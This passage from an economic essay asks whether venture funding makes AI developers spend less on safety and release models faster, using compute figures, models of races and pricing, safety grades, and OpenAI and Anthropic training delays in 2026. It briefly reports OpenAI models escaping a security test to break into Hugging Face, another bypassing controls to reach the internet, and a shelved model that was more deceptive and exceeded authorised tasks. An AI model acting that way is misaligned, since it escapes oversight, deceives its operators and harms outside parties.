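A limit on the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would not have reduced Microsoft's revenue from the company. Weiss also mentions reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies Altman had a stake in, including the fusion startup Helion.

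Venture funds and employees have fewer ways around a cap on returns because they earn most of their gains from shares. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 round demanded that the company remove its caps, which suggests that the caps mattered to them.

Anthropic doesn't cap investors' returns, but it does have non-voting shares, whose holders can still have a commercial interest in its decisions. The chip company AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached certain milestones. This gives AMD a commercial reason to want Anthropic to install more of its chips quickly.

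### How a cap changes an owner's view of risk

Weiss's last objection to caps is that they may make owners too financially cautious to support safety work. An owner near the cap has little to gain if the company's value rises and much to lose if it falls, so they may reject a safety investment that costs money now and pays off only later.

In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and each can veto a new safety feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. An uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million can't gain from it and loses $2.5 million on average. A cap of $5 million would make the owner indifferent, and a cap of $500 million would have no effect.

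The result depends on a safety feature that makes the company's value less certain. Many safety measures work more like insurance. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth only $10 million. A safety measure would prevent the accident but leave the company worth $95 million for certain. An owner of half the company with no cap on returns would lose an average of $2.5 million from the measure and oppose it. An owner with the same stake but returns capped at $50 million would gain an average of $2 million and support it.

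A cap on investors' returns set near the expected payout encourages owners to spend money preventing disasters that would hurt the company, but it discourages research with an uncertain payoff. OpenAI's history can't show which effect is stronger, because its investors had no formal veto over safety decisions and the company has since replaced their capped stakes with ordinary shares.

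## How much AI developers spend on safety

A trust or a nonprofit board can leave directors free to spend on safety, but the directors still decide how much. The incentives described so far suggest that a venture-backed developer would readily fund safety work that customers, regulators or the next round's investors can see, such as passing a well-known test. They also suggest that it would spend too little on work that mostly protects outsiders or brings benefits after its investors have sold their shares, such as research on controlling far more capable future models.

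Any company that wants profit has some reason to behave this way. If venture finance adds to the problem, the pattern should be stronger at venture-funded developers than at Google DeepMind or Meta.

### What the published figures measure

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure excludes computing power used to serve paying customers, safety staff salaries, and revenue lost by delaying a release.

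One week is a short sample, because safety's share of computing can fall without any cut in safety work. If a developer uses 6 of 100 units of computing for safety and then starts a training run that needs another 50, the share drops to 4%. Anthropic also produced the estimate itself, although it writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

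In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses Anthropic's accounts to estimate that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of its spending on computing. If the share was that high and everything else went to research, safety research used about 4% of Anthropic's total computing. This figure is rough because it combines one week of computing with spending over a much longer period.

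The 6% also cannot be converted into dollars. Anthropic's $9.7 billion bill for research computing and infrastructure covers the first half of 2026, which ended before the measured week began, and it may include costs that the estimate leaves out.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. According to OpenAI, the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. It is mandatory for the company's most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

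Monitoring adds $20 million to the cost of a training run that would otherwise use $100 million of computing, or a sixth of the new total. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would raise the company's total computing bill by 5%. OpenAI could have this overhead and still use more or less than 6% of its research computing for safety, so the two companies' figures can't be compared.

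OpenAI says it will not charge customers for the monitoring, but it has its own reasons to pay for it. It announced the system after some of its models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. It also announced a pause in development, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as its first related to safety. Because everyone could see whose models were responsible for the break-in, even a developer that cared only about profit would pay something to prevent a repeat.

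### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on keeping superintelligent AI under human control. It created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do this work.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the computing OpenAI had already secured. If the company's computing capacity doubled every year and the team received the promised amount at a steady rate, the team's share would fall from 20% to 1.25% after four years. Over that time, it would receive about 4% of all the computing OpenAI used.

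Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

This fits the prediction well. The research might have taken years to produce any benefit, much of that benefit would have gone to outsiders, and no customer or regulator had a contract or rule to enforce the promise. But investors may have had little to do with it. OpenAI was short of computers because ChatGPT was so popular, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months before leaving. Leike then moved to Anthropic, which had also raised venture money.

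OpenAI's pledge had no published schedule and no outside auditor. A similar pledge would now be easier to check. Anthropic describes computing power as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

### What more computing for safety would cost

Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a proposal that Gan cites. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although it is a share of computing alone, and budgets also include salaries.

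Developers have to take extra computing power for safety from either serving customers or training their next model. Anthropic describes its computers as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand for them has historically exceeded supply.

Gan's model estimates the effect of a developer's choices in an 18-month scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At the start, the developer uses 50% of its computing to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. Halving the share used to make models more capable delays the end of the scenario by 4.1 months.

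Gan assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated computers, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s. Compared with the speed at 5%, safety learning proceeds at

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%.

In the scenario, taking computing power from customers and using more of it for safety early on lowers the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over 18 months. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The starting risks and the assumptions about how well safety research works come mostly from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no one has measured them.

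If owners believed these numbers, they would want to spend more on safety out of self-interest, because lowering the risk from 75% to 51% nearly doubles the chance that their company survives. Limited liability can't explain why they would refuse to, since they would lose everything in the catastrophe. They might think the risk is much lower, or expect a competitor to cause the same disaster if they slowed down.

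Using Anthropic's accounts, Gan finds that taking computing power for safety work from research on more capable models would cost customers less than taking it from the services they use. But developers might like this option least, because that research produces the next model, which they need to keep up with competitors and impress investors.

### Safety that business customers pay for

A developer can recover some of its safety spending through higher fees. In Tsoy's model of an AI supplier and several competing travel agencies, events happen in this order:

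1. The supplier decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the supplier.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

Using the model lowers an agency's costs, but the agency loses money when the model makes a mistake, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation. Training makes mistakes rarer, with each extra amount helping less than the last. If x is the total amount of useful training, the agency wants the x that minimises

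A × b / x^β + λx

Here b measures how costly a poorly trained model's mistakes are, β how quickly training reduces them, and λ the price of training. A is the amount of profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. The best choice is

x = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

If the supplier has already provided this much, the agency adds nothing.

Competition gives each agency a reason to choose a higher x than would be best for the agencies as a group. An agency with fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can cut prices and win travellers from the others, but the group gains nothing when travellers switch agencies. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency chooses about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profits. With two agencies, the excess is about 15%.

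When five agencies compete instead of two, each has fewer customers, so it gains less from reducing mistakes. In this example, each of the five ends up with about 17% less safety training than each of the two. Competition can therefore make firms spend more than is good for their joint profits while leaving each with a less safe system.

The supplier's spending on safety training depends on the fees the agencies pay it. Suppose the five agencies do no safety training of their own, and extra training by the supplier would save each of them $2 million. The supplier and the agencies would together gain from any training that cost less than $10 million. But if they have equal bargaining power, each agency's fee rises by only $1 million, so the supplier won't spend more than $5 million.

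Charging for each use weakens the incentive further. A per-use fee raises an agency's cost per booking, which helps its competitors, so the agency resists a high fee more strongly. In the five-agency example, the supplier would recover about $4.3 million instead of $5 million. If the model is right, Anthropic has this problem, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage.

The economic model also leaves out harms other than catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare excludes the direct harm that mistakes do to consumers, though an extension includes it. The economic model also omits harm to people who have no dealings with the supplier or the agencies, such as the victims of a criminal who uses the AI model. The main version has only one supplier, so no other developer can release a less safe AI model first. In that version, the supplier pays no damages and its reputation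 doesn't suffer when its AI model makes a mistake.

The owners in this model want profit, whether they are a venture fund or Google. So if developers spend freely on reliability and little on preventing rare disasters, ordinary commercial incentives could explain it, even if venture finance plays no part.

### Venture-backed developers compared with Google DeepMind and Meta

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to slow the development of the most powerful AI, published safety grades for eight developers. Outside experts judged each company's risk assessments, safety plans, governance and openness, among other things.

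| Developer | Main sources of money at the time | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture investors, Amazon and Google | C+ |
| OpenAI | Venture investors, Microsoft and SoftBank | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | C |
| xAI | Venture and sovereign investors | D |
| Z.ai | Venture investors and Chinese state funds | D |
| Meta | Its own profits | D |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | D |
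| Alibaba Cloud | Its parent company, Alibaba | D− |

On the usual American scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, the four developers with venture investors average about 1.7 and the other four about 1.2, whereas the prediction suggests that those with venture investors would score lower. But randomly splitting the same eight grades into two groups of four would produce a difference at least this large about 31% of the time. The grades within each group also differ by more than the two averages do.

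The grades measure policies and disclosure much more than spending. A company that publishes a detailed safety plan can score well without devoting much computing to it. Venture-backed developers may also disclose more because they have to persuade outside investors and customers to trust them, while Google and Meta already have well-known businesses. All eight companies did worst at preparing for the loss of control over very powerful AI, where none scored above a D. That fits the prediction that companies neglect dangers that arrive late and fall mostly on outsiders, but developers with every kind of owner scored poorly.

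The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identified three subjects that the companies had neglected and seemed unlikely to gain much incentive to study: deliberately building models that misbehave so that researchers can learn from them, the safety of interactions among many AI systems, and the design of systems that are safe from the start. Anthropic has since published several studies of models built to misbehave, so a weak commercial incentive doesn't always prevent such research. A review of papers also misses the safety work that developers keep secret to avoid helping attackers.

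Staffing figures from 2024 give more support to the idea that a rich parent company helps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. In the same month, a similar team at Google DeepMind reported that it had grown by 37% so far that year. However, OpenAI's staff losses followed the dispute over Altman's dismissal, and the two companies may count safety staff differently. Both figures are also more than two years old.

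### Why the effect of finance is hard to isolate

Even a perfect correlation between venture funding and safety spending would prove little with so few companies. Of the five large American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have raised venture money, while Google DeepMind and Meta have no venture investors. If funding were unrelated to safety spending, there would still be a one in ten chance that the three venture-funded companies had the three lowest safety budgets.

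The categories also overlap, because OpenAI and Anthropic rely on cloud companies' money too, and DeepMind had venture investors before Google bought it in 2014.

Developers would also have to distinguish safety work from product work in the same way. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition of work that makes AI more capable. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let developers relabel capability research as safety.

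Outsiders can already estimate how much computing each large developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, but its totals combine research, training and customer use. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Auditors would check that the computers they could see were being used as reported and that the company had no others hidden.

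Founders' beliefs affect both a company's fundraising and its spending. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company with safety as its stated purpose, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as its first goal. The founders might have spent more on safety than their competitors regardless of who funded them. They may also have attracted investors who cared about safety or would at least tolerate its cost. A simple comparison of companies with different investors would therefore credit the investors with the founders' choices.

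Competition is the influence on safety spending that is hardest to separate from finance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: impatience for future gains, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, and competition between developers. A venture fund's deadline could make a company more impatient, but a company with patient owners would still face competition. Anthropic expects to divide its computing power differently if developers agree to slow down together, which suggests that competitors affect its choices.

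Venture investors can also increase competition by funding new developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model in which dividing the same resources among more developers shifts them from safety towards speed. If venture funding had this effect, Google would also be under pressure to move faster and might cut its own safety spending. Comparing Google with venture-backed developers would then miss some of the effect of venture finance, because Google's spending would have changed too.

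With regular audited figures on safety spending, researchers could follow each company over time and better test whether financing pressure or competition affects it. If financing pressure matters, safety's share of research computing should fall in the months before a funding round and recover afterwards. If competition matters more, the share should fall when a rival releases a stronger model, whether or not the company needs money. OpenAI is still raising private money, so its figures could help distinguish the two effects.

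## How quickly AI developers release models, and when they wait

Outsiders rarely see how much a developer budgets for safety, but they can see when it releases a model and sometimes learn how long it tested the model first. The incentives described so far favour releasing models quickly, because an early release brings in revenue and fast revenue growth brings better terms in the next funding round. By the upper estimate given earlier, a one-month delay could cost Anthropic almost $2 billion a quarter. This pressure is likely to lead developers to shorten their tests and weaken any promise to pause.

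Competition alone predicts the same behaviour, so a hurried release doesn't show that investors caused the hurry.

### A race with no investors in it

Suppose two developers have each finished a model and can either release it today or test it for another month. If both make the same choice, each earns $5 billion from its model. If only one releases today, it takes $2 billion of the other's profit. The extra month of testing saves a developer's owners $1 billion in expected accident costs. The table shows what one developer earns, including that saving.

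| | Competitor waits | Competitor releases today |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Developer releases today | $7 billion | $5 billion |

The developer earns $1 billion more by releasing today, whatever the competitor does. The competitor faces the same choice, so both release and earn $5 billion each, although each would earn $6 billion if both waited. Harm to outsiders doesn't appear in the table, because neither developer pays for it.

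Now let g be the profit a developer takes from its competitor by being first, and a the accident costs that its owners save by testing. Let f be what being first adds to the price of its shares in the next funding round. The developer releases today if

g + f > a

A company that funds AI from its own profits has an f of about zero. In the table, g is $2 billion and a is $1 billion, so even that company releases without waiting. Venture money changes the decision only when g and a are close. If g were $0.8 billion, the self-funded company would wait, but a startup with an f of $0.5 billion would release.

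The comparisons suggested for safety spending also apply here. If Google and Meta hurry as much as venture-backed developers, competition is probably enough to explain the haste. If investors matter, developers should be least willing to wait just before they raise money and most willing just after. If competition matters, developers should wait more readily when they are well ahead or when their competitors have slowed down, because g is then smaller.

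### Shorter tests

The best-known reports of shortened tests concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had fit safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

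That may be partly true, and testing each model for less time doesn't always mean less testing overall. A company that tests eight successive versions for three weeks each spends almost as long on testing as one that tests a single model for six months. But some dangers take time to find. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

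The timing isn't clear evidence of pressure from investors. OpenAI had just agreed to its deal with SoftBank, but the deal's condition concerned the company's legal form, not its models. OpenAI's competitors were a more immediate threat, since DeepSeek and Google had both released strong models in the previous three months.

Google, which has no venture investors, has shown similar haste. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that a manager responsible for AI ethics had overruled colleagues who thought the chatbot Bard wasn't ready to launch. The manager said more senior leaders had made the final decision. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

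These cases show that competition can make a company hurry even without venture finance. We can't tell from them whether Google hurries as much as OpenAI, because no one has published comparable testing times for the two companies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set safety requirements that became stricter as models grew more capable. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too powerful for its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on who could make Anthropic stop, points out that the original policy also allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them.

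Anthropic loosened the policy in steps. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptions, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the general commitment to pause with regular reports on risk, outside review in some cases, and goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding.

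Version 3.0 retains a narrower commitment to delay. If Anthropic has a lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until it can make that case or no longer has a lead. This fits the race model, in which a developer with a long lead loses little by waiting.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason, telling TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. GovAI, an AI policy research group, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. But it warned that other companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken theirs too.

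OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The wording of both policies fits the race explanation, but it is weak evidence against the investor explanation, because a company worried about its investors would be unlikely to say so in a safety policy.

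Anthropic dropped its commitment in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, but the timing is weak evidence that the two were connected. Anthropic announced the round on 12 February, so investors had agreed to invest before the new policy came out, although they may have known about it in advance. Anthropic also raised money often. It announced or closed large investments in at least five of the twelve months to May 2026, so a policy change in a randomly chosen month would have had at least a 40% chance of coinciding with one.

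In late February Anthropic also lost a $200 million Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. The refusal is evidence that the company was not removing every obstacle to growth to please its new investors.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes a stronger case for the influence of finance because its argument doesn't depend on any one deal. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, and PitchBook calculated that its revenue would have to reach $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify that price. A company with that valuation can't easily keep a promise to stop growing, whoever its investors are. The essay notes that Anthropic's policy weakened as its valuation rose. But over the same years its models became more capable and its competitors stronger, and the history of one company isn't enough to separate these causes.

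### OpenAI's delays in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this and the break-in at Hugging Face as the two reasons for slowing down.

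OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said it needed the time to bring its monitoring, security and training methods up to the standard its coming models required. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. By 23 October, OpenAI had described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it would resume training with stronger defences.

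The August pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's investors. Revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while the operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up with Anthropic. Under the financing explanation, a company should be least willing to slow down at such a time.

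The pause probably cost little revenue at first. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Mowshowitz lists Astra among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, which suggests that customers were using Astra by the end of September.

Outsiders also could not verify OpenAI's reasons. 刘 reports that some online commenters suspected marketing, or thought a laboratory could cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. But the break-in was real, so OpenAI needed to repair its defences.

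A second decision is better evidence against the prediction because it affected a product that was nearly ready to sell. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model had been more deceptive and had struggled to keep to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited two months at most.

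OpenAI was then seeking money from private investors, so the financing explanation would predict a release. But business customers don't want a model that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, and much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself. OpenAI's decision to wait shows that a developer will delay a release to fix a fault its customers would notice, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers they would not notice.

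OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing until 2027 is not good evidence of caution about AI, because a company with slow growth and large losses has ordinary financial reasons to wait for a better moment. The delay means that investors must wait longer before they can easily sell their shares, and OpenAI had to look for private money instead. It also lets the company avoid publishing quarterly results while it repairs its safety systems.

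### Anthropic's delay around its listing

When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, as Constantin reported. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

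Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay its next AI model. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

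The passage describing the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), is about training, though some headlines called the delay a pause in releases. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers can still use all of the company's current models.

The immediate cost is therefore low. If each employee costs $1 million a year, 100 employees cost $100 million, or less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The delay may even raise revenue for a while. Demand for Anthropic's computers usually exceeds supply, so it can use some of the machines it had reserved for training to serve customers.

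The larger cost would come later, if the finished model also arrives six weeks late. That delay could cost about $2.6 billion a quarter, using the same method as the earlier upper estimate and third-quarter levels of revenue and growth. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic seems to have decided on this delay while it was still selling shares in its public offering, when f should have been at its highest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect its weights. This is apparently the same delay, so Anthropic had told buyers about it in writing. The delay would fit the financing explanation better if the company had made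 the decision after the offering, which raised more money than any before it and brought f close to zero.

Competition explains the timing somewhat better. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and OpenAI had been delaying its largest training runs since August. With its main competitor moving more slowly, Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. But Google had not announced a similar pause, and the safety concerns of Anthropic's founders could have led to the same decision.

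The delay also shows that a weaker promise doesn't always mean less caution. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that by June 2026, traders on a prediction market gave only about a 2% chance that Anthropic's policy would ever lead to a pause. Five months later, the company delayed training even though no rule clearly required it to. It could have reversed that decision at any time, which a binding commitment would have made harder.

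### How investors responded

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November to $106.45, their highest close since the listing, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The rise added $190 billion to the company's value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion. This would be surprising if investors had thought the delay would badly damage the business.

But on the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in several cybersecurity companies rose 8% to 12%, and investors may have taken the report as a sign of how capable Anthropic's models had become. The Nasdaq index also rose 1.45% that day. Alphabet gained 7.4%, and its stake in Anthropic can explain only a small part of that. 정 also suggests that some buyers were looking for a bargain, because the shares had fallen below the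 $83 offer price the week before.

The share price also kept rising long after the essay came out. Early in the day the shares were up about 8%, at $98.85 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), and about half of the day's gain came after that. Investors already knew about the delay before this later rise, and those who had read the prospectus had known for at least eleven days.

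To measure how investors reacted to the delay, a researcher would normally subtract the movement of similar shares from the movement of Anthropic's and compare the remainder with the company's usual daily swings. But Anthropic had traded for only six days, during which its shares had opened 34% above the offer price and then fallen below it. That history is too short and turbulent to show what a usual swing is. Suppose investors thought the delay reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, or about $12 billion. Without the delay, the shares would have risen by about 17% instead of 16%, and no one could have detected the difference.

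Even if the delay did cause a rise, the rise could have several explanations. Investors might expect fewer accidents or more trust from customers. They might also expect the rules that Amodei proposed in the same essay to slow Anthropic's competitors.

OpenAI has no daily share price. Its valuation rose between March and November despite the pauses, but by less than the company had hoped. The shortfall could be due to its slow growth just as easily as to its caution. *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that promises by both companies in September to slow down worried some startups that build on their models.

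Investors didn't visibly react to the weaker pause policy either. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and SaferAI's low grades were public throughout. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that markets reward visible safety decisions, such as refusing the Pentagon's terms, and ignore those made inside a training programme. The November delay was a training decision, and investors learned about it only because Anthropic told them.

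### Why executives ask for rules that bind everyone

Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if other developers do too, its chief executive wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In his view, limiting the speed of progress would need an agreement among developers in democratic countries, and later one with authoritarian governments. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

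The earlier table shows why a developer might refuse to wait alone but ask for a law that makes everyone wait. It would earn $4 billion instead of $5 billion if it waited alone, but each developer would earn $6 billion if a law made both wait. An executive who cared only about profit would therefore support the law, so asking for one doesn't prove that an executive cares about the public.

A private agreement between the two would be hard to enforce, because each would gain by breaking it. It could also be illegal, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination would need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for both collective action by developers and government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said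 that developers may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and becomes harder to monitor (Abdullahi (2026), *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

Anthropic's November proposals give a rough measure of how much competition matters. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but on its own Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days. Competitive pressure seems to be one reason. On Mowshowitz's reading of its listing documents, the company told investors that its main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its competitors if this failed. Some of the gap may also reflect caution about a new procedure, because Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment.

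Critics see a different motive. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. The objection applies better to Amodei's proposals for compulsory testing and audits than to his proposed waiting period. Testing and audits would burden a small laboratory more than Anthropic. The waiting period would mostly restrict the leaders, because it applies only to models much more powerful than earlier ones, and it would give everyone else time to catch up.

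Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the idea that Anthropic can improve other companies' behaviour by staying in the lead. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which competitors copy the leader's safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that competitors also copy the leader's speed. Amodei partly concedes the point, writing that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

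A national law would not apply to foreign competitors. Amodei estimates that American developers lead Chinese developers by 6 to 12 months at most. If each waiting period delayed the next generation of models by its full length, four waiting periods would add 8 to 12 months, which could eliminate the entire lead. He therefore combines his plan with limits on chip exports to China and safety talks with the Chinese government.

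## What happens to AI developers after visible failures

Venture investors often say they forgive failure, but they usually mean a company that ran out of money or a product that nobody bought. A product that hurts someone is a different kind of failure, and an investor who tolerates financial losses may have no view on it.

### Patience with companies that don't succeed

*Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measures a venture firm's tolerance for failure by how long it usually kept funding companies that it eventually wrote off. The paper then examines the patents of companies that the firms had backed and that later went public. Companies with more tolerant investors were more innovative, and tolerance mattered most where the risk of failure was high.

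The effect lasted for years after the IPO, when the venture investors had typically sold their shares, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*. It was much stronger when the investors had invested early, and Tian and Wang conclude that early investors seem to influence a startup's culture. They also tested whether tolerant investors had simply backed more inventive companies, and found that this did not explain the result. But every company in the sample had gone public, so the study can't measure how much money patient investors wasted on companies that never did.

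Tian and Wang found that venture firms were less tolerant of failure when they were short of capital or when their managers worried about their own careers, and that inexperienced firms were more exposed to these pressures.

None of this measures tolerance of harm, because venture write-offs and patent counts don't record whether a company injured anyone.

Investors' patience could still affect safety indirectly, in either direction. A founder who doesn't expect to be dismissed for a bad quarter can withdraw a dangerous product or keep selling it. A researcher could find out which happens more often by comparing how quickly companies with patient and impatient investors withdraw products after the first reports of injury.

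### Which harms should worry an investor

An investor who cares only about money should tolerate a failure that leaves growth intact, and react to one that threatens the company's customers, licences or survival. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview published by Morningstar, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes lists the ways a misbehaving AI model could cost Anthropic's investors money: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damaged trust among business customers. Rolfes also treats safety measures as a financial risk, advising investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

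Suppose a harm will cost the company C if someone traces it back, the chance of that is t, and the bill arrives in n years. An investor who wants a yearly return of r values the loss today at

t × C / (1 + r)^n

If a failure has an obvious source and leaves an investor with an immediate $100 million bill, the investor loses the full amount. If the same bill would arrive in six years, with a 10% chance of the harm being traced, an investor who requires a 25% annual return would value the expected loss at only about $2.6 million today. Delayed or untraceable harm should therefore bring the weakest response, however many people it hurts.

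Four cases allow a rough test.

| Company | Who was hurt | What the company changed | Known cost | Later funding or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
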